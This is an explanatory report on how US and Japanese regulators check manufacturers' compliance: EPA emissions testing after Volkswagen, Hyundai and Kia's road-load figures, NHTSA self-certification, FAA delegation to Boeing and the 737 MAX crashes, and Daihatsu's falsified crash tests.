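In September 2015, shortly after making its allegations against Volkswagen public, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under any conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet. In this "special testing", technicians can alter a standard cycle, run a new one, or drive the car on the road with portable equipment. Manufacturers know that the EPA may run such tests but not which ones to expect.

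If a test departs from the standard cycle, software written to recognise that cycle may fail to switch into test mode, and the car's emissions jump. Officials can then ask the manufacturer to explain the jump and check its explanation against the devices listed in its application. The jump alone does not prove a violation, since a disclosed device may be protecting the engine from damage, as the law allows.

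The new screening soon led to a case against Fiat Chrysler. In January 2017 the EPA accused the company of using an illegal defeat device in 3.0-liter diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups from model years 2014 to 2016. The company's US arm pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy over these vehicles in 2022. The EPA had certified all of them under the older system. This is good evidence that off-cycle tests can find what standard ones miss, since the agency and the kind of product were the same and the main change was in the test. But officials were also much more suspicious of diesels after Volkswagen, which probably helped.

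The Inspector General concluded that the EPA's controls now gave "reasonable assurance" of detecting and preventing fraud. The auditors reviewed procedures, interviewed staff and outside experts, watched tests at the laboratory, and confirmed that special testing had increased. They did not examine the controls that existed before 2015 or measure whether manufacturers cheated less after the change, so their conclusion about prevention is a judgement about the system's design. The EPA could hardly have supplied better evidence, because the division that certifies cars had no comprehensive measures of its own success.

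The auditors also found that the division had no written procedures for special testing, and they warned that the agency might drop it when budgets were tight. They recommended writing internal procedures and giving manufacturers general guidance that would not reveal the actual tests. The number of staff working on car compliance had stayed flat since 2012 while applications and the number of cars on the road had grown, and special testing added to the workload. Unpredictable tests take more labor than standard ones because someone has to design them and work out what an odd result means.

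### Gaming an input to the test

Hyundai and Kia obtained flattering results without any software that detected a test. Their case concerned road load, the force that holds back a car moving at constant speed on a smooth, level road. Air resistance, the rolling resistance of the tires and friction in the drivetrain all contribute to it. A dynamometer has to reproduce this force, so the manufacturer first measures it and gives the laboratory the figures. The manufacturer usually does this by letting the car coast down from high speed on a track and recording how quickly it slows.

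If the declared road load is too low, the rollers resist too little and the engine does less work. For example, a car that needs 500 newtons to hold its speed uses 500 kilojoules at the wheels for every kilometre. If the manufacturer declares 450 newtons, the car uses only 450 kilojoules per kilometre on the rollers, which is 10 percent less. The percentage saving over a whole test is smaller, because the engine also has to accelerate the car's mass, but the error still makes both fuel economy and emissions look better than they are.

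If a carmaker understates a car's road load, an EPA confirmatory test that uses the declared figure will reproduce the flattering result, even if the agency runs the test perfectly in its own laboratory with its own staff. To catch the error, the EPA has to measure the road load again. It began auditing carmakers' road-load figures after new regulations in 2012.

In 2014 Hyundai and Kia agreed to pay a $100 million civil penalty in a settlement covering about 1.2 million vehicles. The US government alleged that they had run many coast-down tests and chosen favorable results instead of the average. Coast-down times vary with wind, temperature and the state of the tires, so an engineer who runs enough tests can pick a real result that makes the car look better than it is.

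The fraud was easier to expose than Volkswagen's because anyone with a car, a track and suitable equipment could check the figure. It lasted as long as it did because the regulator rechecked the final result but accepted one of the inputs without checking it.

### Money, staff and mandate in 2026

The EPA still has a legal duty to ensure that new vehicles are tested. *Multi-Pollutant Emissions Standards for Model Years 2027 and Later*, an EPA supporting document for a 2024 rule, quotes the Clean Air Act, which says the head of the agency "shall test, or require to be tested" the new vehicles that manufacturers submit, by whatever method he or she considers suitable. The document adds that the EPA has no discretion to stop its emission programmes. But that wording allows the EPA to leave the testing to manufacturers and sets no minimum share of tests for the agency to repeat, so an administration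 could greatly reduce confirmatory testing without changing the statute.

The budget for the EPA's vehicle and fuel programme has fallen a little and its staffing has fallen more, according to the agency's budget request (EPA, 2026). These figures include more than the laboratory, because the programme also writes standards and runs the renewable fuel scheme.

| Fiscal year | Budget | Full-time staff equivalents |
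|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $111.6 million | 324.8 |
| 2026, enacted | $109.8 million | 265.6 |
| 2027, requested | $104.0 million | 303.7 |

Estimated staffing for 2026 is 18 percent below the previous year's. The request for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, would restore about two-thirds of the lost staffing but cut the total budget by another 5 percent.

Staff numbers may understate the damage if the people who left were hard to replace. Longoria (2025), in *AFGE union workers at Ann Arbor's EPA lab face continuing challenges*, quotes a union officer who says that several departing employees were national experts in work that only one or two people in the country can do. A union has reason to emphasise such losses, but the claim is plausible for a laboratory this specialised. The laboratory was also under threat during the first Trump administration, when von Kaenel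 (2017), in *The lonely fight to save an EPA lab from Trump's climate cuts*, described a rally outside the same building.

The laboratory also has fewer standards to enforce. In February 2026 the EPA repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, along with the related testing and reporting duties, according to Mondaq's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). Limits on nitrogen oxides and other pollutants that directly harm health remain, as do the federal fuel economy standards. A defeat device like Volkswagen's would therefore still be illegal, and a false road-load figure would still distort emissions and fuel economy results. In May the agency proposed delaying stricter pollution limits, known as Tier 4, from model year 2027 to 2029. The proposal would also change the test procedures for certification, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to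 Delay Tier 4 Light- and Medium-Duty Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026).

It is less clear how many cars the laboratory now retests. The EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*, a web page updated in December 2025, mentions only "a portion of all new cars and trucks". In the budget request, the agency promises to keep running confirmatory tests on passenger cars before certification and expects to approve about 4,900 applications in 2027 for vehicles and engines of all kinds.

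The EPA also plans to run compliance oversight tests "where evidence suggests noncompliance", which is a sensible way to spend a small budget on known problems. But it saw no such evidence about Volkswagen until researchers outside the government tested a Jetta using portable emissions equipment carried in the car.

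## How does US vehicle safety work when manufacturers certify themselves?

The EPA retests some prototypes before it approves cars for sale, but NHTSA, which regulates brakes, lights, tires and crash protection, tests cars only after they reach dealers. The first of NHTSA's rules, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, took effect in 1968, and there were more than 60 by 2020 (NHTSA, 2020).

### What the manufacturer must be able to show

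Under *U.S.C. Title 49*, a company may not sell a new vehicle unless it complies with every applicable standard and carries the manufacturer's certification. These requirements are separate, so a company may not sell a car that fails a standard even if it is certified. The certification is a label on the driver's door jamb, according to *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a briefing for Congress (Canis, 2021).

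A manufacturer may not certify a car if, "in exercising reasonable care", it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. The statute doesn't define reasonable care, but NHTSA has defined it piecemeal in letters and notices since the early 1970s. A manufacturer doesn't have to run the government's test, or any physical test. It can rely on computer simulation, engineering analysis or tests of its own design if these give it good grounds to expect the car to pass NHTSA's official test. Following the official procedure exactly is the simplest way to prove care. In 1971 the agency remarked that manufacturers normally set their own test conditions slightly on the "adverse side", which gives them a safety margin. A small company may need less evidence than a large one, because what counts as reasonable depends partly on a company's resources.

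The law doesn't require manufacturers to keep a fixed set of test results. But under *Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance* in the Code of Federal Regulations, officials may inspect whatever test data and other evidence a manufacturer used, so a company that certified by guesswork would have little evidence to show them.

In a 2002 letter, NHTSA explained that a manufacturer that took reasonable care may avoid civil penalties if its vehicles turn out to violate a standard. But it must still stop selling them and carry out a recall, notifying owners and fixing the fault for free.

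The law also requires every standard to be "stated in objective terms". A federal appeals court held in 1972 that compliance must depend on instrument readings, not opinion. NHTSA considers itself bound by the test method in the standard whenever a vehicle can undergo it, because manufacturers are entitled to fair notice. NHTSA can change its laboratory instructions without notice, but the instructions must still fit the standard.

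This makes it hard for NHTSA to copy the special testing that the EPA introduced after the Volkswagen case. If a carmaker tuned a car to the prescribed crash and the car did badly in a slightly different one, NHTSA would have no violation to report. Some standards leave less room for this. One part of the frontal crash standard, for example, covers crashes at any speed up to 35 mph, so a car tuned only for the top speed could still fail. NHTSA can also demand a recall for a safety defect, even if the car meets every standard.

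### From the dealer's lot to a recall

A compliance test and its aftermath can involve seven steps, which NHTSA describes in an overview of its enforcement office:

1. Each year, the office chooses which products to test.
2. It buys the vehicles from dealers. It takes equipment, such as helmets and child seats, from factories, distribution centers or shops.
3. A contract laboratory runs the test. It may use its own techniques or equipment if NHTSA approves them first.
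4. If the product appears to fail, the manufacturer may check the procedure, the calibration of the instruments and the results. It may also examine the failed product and question the laboratory's staff.
5. If doubts remain, the office opens a preliminary evaluation, in which an engineer analyses the data and the office decides whether they strongly indicate a violation.
6. If they do, the office can open a compliance investigation and write to the manufacturer that a recall is indicated.
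7. If the manufacturer still doesn't recall the product, NHTSA can make an initial decision of noncompliance, hold a public hearing and then make a final decision.

NHTSA does not say whether dealers know who is buying. This probably matters little for a car already in stock, because the manufacturer built it for an ordinary customer. Equipment taken from a factory is easier to tamper with, since the manufacturer still controls it.

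NHTSA also calls its selection random, but in the 1980s it was mostly targeted. *Motor Vehicle Safety* (1986), a report from Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes a computer system that gave each model demerits for accidents, complaints, defect investigations, earlier recalls and failed tests. Each recorded accident added ten demerits, and a new model started with 100. NHTSA then took the models with the most demerits and tested them against the standards it had chosen for that year. This is a reasonable way to find faults, but a manufacturer with an older model and few complaints could expect that model not to be tested.

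Manufacturers usually recall noncompliant products before NHTSA orders them to. GAO counted 806 recalls for noncompliance between 1966 and its audit, and NHTSA had formally ordered none of them. Manufacturers started 479 on their own initiative and 327 after NHTSA had begun an investigation.

### How often NHTSA looks

NHTSA tests very few vehicles. It conducted 118 vehicle tests and 373 equipment tests between April 2024 and March 2025, according to its *Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance Quarterly Metrics*. An earlier version of the table gives 117 and 398 for calendar year 2023.

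GAO counted about 400 make and model combinations of passenger car on the US market in the 1980s, each subject to roughly 25 testable standards. That makes about 10,000 pairs of model and standard. If the market were similar today and each test covered one pair, 118 tests would check about 1 percent of the pairs in a year. If each test had a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation, the penalty would have to exceed 100 times the gain from cheating for these tests alone to deter it. Even if a design stayed on sale for five years, the chance of it being tested against a given standard would be only about 5 percent.

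Self-certification must therefore depend mainly on something other than official tests. Manufacturers may be finding and reporting their own mistakes, and recall figures give this some support. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counts 997 recalls in 2025, of which 270, or 27 percent, were for noncompliance with a standard. The rest were for safety defects. NHTSA influenced only 22 of the 270. In 2005, 117 recalls, or 18 percent, were for noncompliance, and NHTSA influenced 45 of them.

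The companies that launched the other 248 recalls in 2025 must have had some way of finding violations after certifying their products. But the figures leave out violations that nobody found or reported, and NHTSA's small share of the recalls could mean either that manufacturers are diligent or that the agency rarely looks for violations.

From 2005 to 2025, NHTSA influenced 12 percent of noncompliance recalls of vehicles but 62 percent of those of equipment, excluding tires and child seats. Carmakers have large engineering departments and brands to protect, which may explain much of the difference. Since 2023, however, NHTSA has influenced only 5 of 48 such equipment recalls, so either equipment makers have become more forthcoming or the agency has been pressing them less.

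### Which standards products fail

GAO's figures for fiscal years 1980 to 1984 show how much failure rates varied between standards:

| Product or feature tested | Approximate share of tests failed |
|---|---|
| Strength of school bus body joints | 80% |
| School bus seating and crash protection | More than 50% |
| Child seats | 19% |
| Motorcycle helmets | 19% |
| Lamps and reflectors | 14% |
| Hydraulic brakes | 11% |
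| Fuel system integrity | 3% |
| Seat belts | 2% |

NHTSA aimed its tests at products it suspected, so these failure rates don't represent everything on sale. A failed test also indicates only a possible violation, which the manufacturer may be able to explain. Still, targeting alone probably doesn't account for a range from 2 to 80 percent. The four highest rates are for school buses, child seats and helmets, which mostly come from more specialised companies than the big carmakers.

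Helmets have done even worse in recent years. *DOT Helmet Failure Rate Is Now 43 Percent*, an article by the motorcycling site webBikeWorld, reports that NHTSA's contract laboratory tested 167 helmets from 2014 to 2019, all sold with the manufacturer's claim that they met the standard. About 43 percent failed the performance tests and 63 percent failed the labelling requirements. The performance tests measure how well a helmet absorbs an impact, resists penetration and stays on the head. Ultimate Motorcycling's *Helmet Testing Failure Rate Revisited* (2023) gives a failure rate of 38 percent for the 228 such helmets tested since 2014.

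The helmet samples are small and may not be representative. In the 1980s, NHTSA engineers chose which equipment to test partly based on complaints. If they still do, the failure rate for all helmets on the market is probably lower than the rate in the tests. According to Ultimate Motorcycling's *2021 DOT Certified Helmet Performance Testing Update* (2021), the 2020 sample was less than half the size of the 2015 sample, while the failure rate stayed at about 40 percent.

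Self-certification works poorly for some products, such as helmets. Buyers can't judge how well a helmet absorbs an impact, and a rider who suffers a head injury in a crash will rarely know whether a compliant helmet would have prevented it. A small importer also has less reputation to lose than a carmaker and less money to pay for a recall. A manufacturer can mislead buyers without gaming a test, by putting the certification label on a helmet it hasn't tested properly. Test results don't show whether a manufacturer did this or was honest but had poor quality control.

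Violations in cars can also be hard to detect. The Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, told GAO that it is almost impossible to identify a violation in a crashed vehicle and connect it to the accident. The department was explaining why accident data were of little use in choosing what to test, but this difficulty also weakens the case for relying on finding violations after sale, at least for features that matter only in a crash.

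### What the auditors found

GAO found that 13 of the 39 standards that NHTSA could test had gone untested for at least five years, including three that it had never tested. Eight of the 13 had higher failure rates when last tested than most of the standards NHTSA kept testing. Bus windows, for example, must hold passengers in during a crash and open as emergency exits. More than half had failed in past tests, yet NHTSA had not tested them since 1980.

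The agency left these gaps because it doubted whether some standards would hold up if a manufacturer challenged a test, and it expected little from testing others. It also chose to test some standards to keep contractors in business, because only a few laboratories could run certain tests and they might close without the work. This was a sensible use of some of the budget because independent testing depends on such laboratories, though it left less money for finding violations.

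The department argued that it could deter manufacturers without testing every standard and every model each year. This is right in principle, because a manufacturer only has to believe that a test is possible. But NHTSA makes its test results public, so a manufacturer could see which standards the agency had not tested for a decade. In 1991 Congress required the department to keep a five-year plan for testing the standards it considers testable. The law lets the department change its priorities at any time and sets no minimum number of tests.

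NHTSA was also slow to deal with the failures it found. GAO examined 223 investigations that closed between late 1982 and the time of its audit. NHTSA completed 57 percent within a year, but some took as long as seven years. The enforcement office sent 47 of these cases to the agency's lawyers to consider a fine, and the lawyers imposed fines in only 14.

NHTSA settled 45 cases in fiscal years 1981 to 1985 for tiny fines, totaling $184,000, or about $4,100 each. The law at the time capped fines at $1,000 per violation and $800,000 for a related series. Congress has since raised those limits considerably, but a recall can still cost a manufacturer more than the fine. The average vehicle recall for noncompliance in 2025 covered about 31,000 vehicles, so even a $100 repair would cost over $3 million if every owner brought the car in. Many owners don't, and manufacturers completed an average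 of 73 percent of the repairs in vehicle recalls from 2024. The missed repairs save manufacturers money but leave faulty cars on the road.

In a later audit, the Department of Transportation OIG (2021), the department's internal watchdog, found that NHTSA's enforcement office had no documented standard procedures or training for reviewing its contract laboratories' test reports. The office had also not put its guidance for compliance investigations into practice. Hiring an independent laboratory removes the manufacturer's influence over the measurement, but agency staff still have to spot errors in the report and recognise marginal failures. Without a common procedure, two engineers could treat the same result differently.

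The auditors also found that NHTSA missed the 120-day response deadline for 87.5 percent of the petitions about safety standards that it received between March 2016 and December 2020. Such delays leave outdated standards in force, so even a truthful certificate may mean little. NHTSA agreed to all six of the auditors' recommendations.

### Cars that the agency cannot test

Self-certification is harder to check when a car can't undergo the official test. For example, the standard for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, requires a machine to turn the steering wheel in a precise pattern, but a driverless car may not have a steering wheel.

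In 2016 NHTSA told Google that a manufacturer couldn't certify a car without a steering wheel unless the agency had some way to verify compliance. The manufacturer would have had to fit a steering wheel just for the test, obtain an exemption or wait for new rules. NHTSA reversed this position in its 2020 notice because the law requires only a level of performance, and a test procedure is only a way of measuring it. A manufacturer could now certify the car using simulations, different test manoeuvres or another way of controlling the vehicle, as long as it took reasonable care. It still needed an exemption to leave out a part that the standard itself required, such as the foot control in the brake standard.

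NHTSA's reading of the statute is plausible, and the 2016 rule forced manufacturers to design cars around old test equipment. But self-certification works only if someone can later prove that a certificate is false. The agency promised to find other ways to determine whether cars that don't suit that equipment are safe enough. However, it would probably need the manufacturer's software and help to steer a car without a steering wheel through a test, which would make it more dependent on the company it was checking. In its *Comments on Notice Regarding the Applicability of NHTSA FMVSS Test Procedures* (2021), AAMVA, the association of state vehicle administrators, left the assessment of designs to NHTSA but stressed that manufacturers must remain accountable for safety.

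### Are self-certified cars less safe?

American cars have become much safer under self-certification. An NHTSA study cited by Canis estimated that safety technologies associated with the federal standards saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. It also estimated that the risk of death was 56 percent lower in 2012 than in 1960, after allowing for the growth in driving. But because the study compares cars with and without these technologies, it can't show whether type approval would have saved more lives or fewer.

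Researchers at the University of Michigan and SAFER, a Swedish traffic safety research centre, compared US and European cars more directly. They used detailed crash records from both regions to estimate the risk of serious injury or death in similar crashes. The European cars appeared safer in frontal and side crashes, and the US cars in rollovers.

Neither result isolates the effect of certification. The US and Europe had different safety standards and enforced them differently, so a car could do better in a rollover because of what the standards required rather than who checked compliance. The cars also differed in size and design, and statistical adjustments can't remove every difference between two sets of roads, drivers and crash records. Consumer crash ratings gave manufacturers on both continents another reason to exceed the legal minimum. If approval before sale made cars generally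 safer, the European cars should have had an advantage in rollovers too, unless something else outweighed it.

Researchers could make a better comparison by buying ordinary cars in both markets and testing each against the standards it was supposed to meet. The failure rates would show how often each system lets a noncompliant car reach a customer, but not how many injuries those failures cause.

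## What happens when a manufacturer's own staff do the work behind an official approval?

Unlike NHTSA, the FAA approves products before sale, but it leaves much of the work to manufacturers' employees under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program. When it created the program, the FAA (2005) explained that the US government had relied on private individuals to examine and inspect aircraft since at least 1927 and had begun to authorize whole companies in the 1950s.

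The FAA delegated this work mainly because of its workload. It cited a 1993 estimate that its certification work had grown fivefold in 50 years. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. These are rough figures from an informal source, but there is little dispute that the agency would need far more staff to do the work alone.

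### Who works for whom

Boeing pays the members of its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) unit. Under the 2005 rule it also chose them, and the FAA reviewed its choices until the company had shown it could pick qualified people. Boeing and other manufacturers objected to this review, arguing that the FAA should oversee the organization and let the company oversee the individual members. The FAA kept the review but expected to drop it for experienced companies.

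The FAA can suspend or withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason, and the company can't appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. This is formally a stronger power than most regulators have over a licensed firm, but the FAA must then do the work itself, so the threat is credible only if the agency has spare inspectors and engineers.

The unit can work on more than one kind of approval, and disputes about Boeing often confuse them:

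| Approval | What it establishes | What Boeing's staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate, or an amendment to one | The design meets the safety rules | Find that parts of the design comply, where the FAA has delegated this |
| Production certificate | The factory can repeatedly build aircraft to that design | Run the company's quality system, which the FAA audits |
| Airworthiness certificate | One finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly | Inspect the aircraft and issue the certificate, when the FAA allows it |

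An airworthiness certificate can be correct and still cover a dangerous aircraft, because the inspector compares the aircraft with the approved design. If the design has a fault, every aircraft that matches it has the same fault.

The FAA said in 2005 that the program did not introduce "any type of self-certification". It also claimed, based on its experience managing delegated organizations, that their approvals were as good as its own. Fourteen of the 36 commenters opposed the rule, and some wanted the agency to hire more inspectors instead. The FAA replied that critics were generalizing from a few bad cases, but the 737 MAX later added a much more serious one.

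### Software that outgrew its safety analysis

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and in March 2017 it approved a new version, the 737 MAX, by amending the existing type certificate. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to show that the parts it has changed, and the areas those changes affect, comply with the rules, but it doesn't have to reassess the rest of the aircraft.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examined how this worked for the MAX. The FAA commissioned the review from a team drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities. The team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, but that the rule dealt with changes one at a time and did not require anyone to analyze how they all interacted in the complete aircraft.

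One of the changes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software counteracted the aircraft's tendency to pitch its nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). It moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them.

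*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Transportation Committee, 2020) describes the consequences. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, another false reading triggered it four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff. The two crashes killed 346 people on board.

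Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed windup turns, in which the load on the wings grows as the turn tightens. It later adapted the software to work at low speeds too. The chair of the joint review said this changed MCAS from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one.

A manufacturer analyzes such a system in a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways a function could fail and rates how serious each failure would be. The rating determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and verify the system. If the software becomes more powerful but the rating stays the same, engineers will check it against a standard meant for a less dangerous system.

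The joint review found that Boeing did not consistently update this assessment, or the wider system safety assessment, as MCAS changed. No one evaluated the possible effects on the flight deck or identified the extra work a failure could create for the crew.

In its analysis, Boeing also assumed that a pilot who felt strong forces on the controls would immediately relieve them, for example by adjusting the stabilizer. This assumption came from FAA guidance. The crews of both accident flights faced many simultaneous warnings and responded differently.

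A flight the day before the Lion Air crash shows why it was risky to assume that every crew would overcome the fault within moments. The same aircraft had the same fault, and its two pilots struggled until a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told them to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The crew landed safely. The House committee also describes a test scenario in which the response took ten seconds and Boeing's own test pilot considered the outcome "catastrophic".

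### What the FAA did not know

The FAA office that oversees Boeing delegated a large share of the approvals on the MAX to the company's unit. According to the joint review, the office had too few specialists on the program, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects. The office had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it.

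DOT OIG's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

This was partly a failure to ask for information and partly a failure to share it. The joint review found that Boeing had not presented MCAS as a complete function in the documents it sent the FAA, and that the documents were so extensive and fragmented that it was hard to judge whether the aircraft complied. Information about MCAS was also removed from the draft flight crew manual during certification. As a result, the FAA board that evaluates pilot training was not fully aware of the system and could not properly assess what pilots needed to learn.

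The House committee went further and found that Boeing had withheld "crucial information" from the FAA, airlines and pilots in several critical instances, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan. Its conclusions about motive therefore deserve more caution than its account of events, for which the staff had some 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

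The investigators disagreed about how far delegation was to blame. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" and Boeing's influence over its regulator among the House report's five themes, and the committee itself spoke of regulatory capture. The joint review held that extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged, and noted that most aviation authorities delegate.

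The evidence better supports the joint review's position. FAA engineers might well have approved the same design if they had done the delegated work themselves from the same outdated assessments. Hyundai and Kia's false road-load figures misled the EPA in much the same way.

But delegation made the mistake harder to correct. A regulator decides which tasks to keep by judging their risks, which it learns about largely from the manufacturer. MCAS looked like a minor function at first, so the FAA gave it little attention and was unlikely to notice when it became dangerous.

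The joint review also heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA on the MAX, and it recommended giving them open lines of communication with FAA engineers "without fear of punitive action". The reports show that the legal separation between a unit member and the employer did not fully protect the member at work, though they don't show that pressure caused anyone to approve MCAS wrongly.

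Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the agency's regulations. The inspector general also found that they had followed the established process, so they were largely right. The House committee thought this made matters worse, because two planes of a compliant design had crashed within five months. The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. The agency also accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

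Boeing also had influence over work that the FAA did itself. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation that began with whistleblowers found that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests were part of the effort to return the grounded MAX to service.

### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but limited it in several ways:

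- For a critical design feature of an airliner, the FAA may not delegate a finding of compliance until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will respond.
- A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can move important flight controls or change the flight path without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must approve the individual members of an airliner manufacturer's unit, which ended the plan to let experienced companies choose them alone.
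- A company may not interfere with unit members' work for the FAA, and the agency must act to limit such interference.

The first two changes respond directly to MCAS. They address the weakness that mattered most by making the agency examine the assumptions before it delegates the work. But they can't guarantee that a manufacturer will recognize a critical feature or describe it honestly.

The ban on interference has been slow to work. In September 2022 the FAA told companies to revise their manuals so that they would report alleged interference. DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that Boeing took more than nine months to implement the new reporting requirements. Before that, Boeing had taken almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation. Afterwards it did so within seven days, but still left out details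 the FAA needed to judge Boeing's investigations.

The auditors reviewed 34 allegations of undue pressure. The FAA had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for more than 454 days on average. An employee who waits over a year for an answer after reporting a manager will probably discourage colleagues from reporting. The number of allegations alone isn't enough to determine how common pressure is, since a better reporting system can produce more reports.

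The act also required a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety management and culture. The panel began work in January 2023 and reported in February 2024, according to the FAA's page *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. Boeing staff told the panel that they thought the company's new safety management system should run in parallel with its existing ones. The inspector general's auditors found a similar separation in the factories, where findings from the quality system did not feed into the safety system.

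### Who signs for each finished aircraft

In November 2019, the FAA decided that only its own employees could issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022 because of production problems. Boeing kept the rest of its delegated authority. Both decisions came before the 2024 door-plug accident, which Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) gives as the reason Boeing lost the authority to issue these certificates.

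FAA managers said that unit members were most likely to face pressure during the final inspection, because the certificate is the last step before Boeing can deliver an aircraft. When Boeing's staff did these inspections, the company could present an aircraft at any time and leave the inspector too little time before a delivery. When the FAA's inspectors did them, the agency controlled the schedule. The FAA could presumably require the same scheduling control for inspections by Boeing's staff, which would be a modest reform.

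In August 2023 FAA officials asked to return the authority to Boeing. The official who drafted the request cited a steady improvement in quality, but the inspector general's auditors analyzed the same inspections of 737s and found that the average number of issues per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month, or nearly three from December 2020 to July 2023. More thorough inspectors could also have caused the rise, but a rise hardly supports a claim of improvement. The FAA had done only three inspections of the 787 before the request.

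The FAA told the auditors that it had criteria for returning the authority but could not produce them. The managers behind the request also didn't know that another part of their branch had open investigations into undue pressure.

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. A photograph taken at Boeing's factory showed the panel without bolts in three visible places. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier, when only FAA employees could issue certificates for the MAX, so an FAA employee must have cleared it. An independent inspector at the end of production can miss a fault that later work has covered. This supports the FAA's argument that its inspectors are more useful earlier in production.

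### The alternating weeks

The FAA (2025) let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from September 29, 2025, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) restored Boeing's full authority for both models from July 20, 2026, saying that over the previous eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

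Alternating weeks made the comparison fairer because both groups inspected aircraft from the same factories in the same months, so a new supplier or a gradual improvement in quality should have affected both about equally. FAA managers had also said in 2023 that they couldn't judge Boeing's measures to prevent undue pressure until Boeing employees were doing the inspections again, and this arrangement let them do so.

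However, the FAA's announcement contains no figures, such as the number of aircraft each side inspected or the average number of findings. It also gives no definition of a finding and no threshold for calling the results comparable. An outsider can't tell whether the agency compared hundreds of similar inspections or relied on a general impression. This omission matters because in 2023 the FAA's account of its own data contradicted the data.

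Boeing also knew which weeks were the FAA's, so it could have prepared aircraft more carefully for those weeks or saved the difficult ones for its own. Suppose aircraft arrived with an average of five faults in FAA weeks and the agency's inspectors found 80 percent of them, or four per aircraft. If aircraft arrived with eight faults in Boeing's weeks and its staff reported only half, the average would also be four, even though Boeing's staff missed four times as many faults. There is no evidence that this happened, but equal counts can't rule it out.

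The agency could have ruled out most of this by waiting until Boeing declared an aircraft ready and then choosing at random who would inspect it. It could also have reinspected a random sample of the aircraft that Boeing's staff had passed, which would have directly measured what they missed. It mentions neither in its announcement.

Boeing also had an unusually strong reason to inspect carefully while its authority was at stake. Now that Boeing issues every routine certificate, the FAA no longer has a comparison group unless it inspects some finished aircraft itself. A trial of this kind also provides little evidence about rare, serious faults. Even if Boeing's staff had cleared 200 aircraft without missing a serious fault, the true rate of such misses could still be as high as about one aircraft in 67, at 95 percent confidence.

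The FAA plans to use the inspectors it has freed to watch critical assembly stages and study production trends. Inspectors could then catch a missing bolt before a wall panel hides it. But the inspector general's 2024 audit found that inspectors seldom made unscheduled visits or worked outside the first shift on weekdays, although some of the more than 6,800 final assembly processes for the 737 and 787 took place only at other times. Boeing could also change its task schedule without notice. The FAA agreed to the audit's 16 recommendations, according to the aviation magazine Flying. How much the return of authority improves safety will depend on whether the freed inspectors now visit when Boeing doesn't expect them.

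None of this relates to the kind of failure that caused the MCAS crashes, because an inspector who compares a finished aircraft with its approved design would have passed every MAX with the original software. The FAA still decides whether to approve new versions of the design. In October 2026 it was close to a decision on the larger MAX 10, according to Ostrower's *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10*.

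### Japan's falsified approval tests

Japanese carmakers run many of the tests behind government type approval themselves. The transport ministry relies on the results their engineers submit, although these engineers don't formally represent the ministry the way ODA members represent the FAA. In 2023 Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, admitted that its staff had cheated in side-crash tests, in one case by altering the lining of a door.

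An independent committee that Daihatsu appointed reported in December 2023 that it had found 174 more irregularities in 25 kinds of test. They affected 64 models, including discontinued cars and some that Daihatsu built for other brands, and the oldest dated from 1989. The committee sorted them into three groups:

| Kind of irregularity | Number |
|---|---|
| False statements in test reports or applications | 143 |
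| Improper changes to the test vehicle or set-up | 28 |
| Manipulation of the original data | 3 |

In some crash tests, engineers set off airbags with a timer instead of the crash sensor used in cars on sale. A ministry official who read the report would see that the airbag had opened at the right moment, but not whether the sensor worked.

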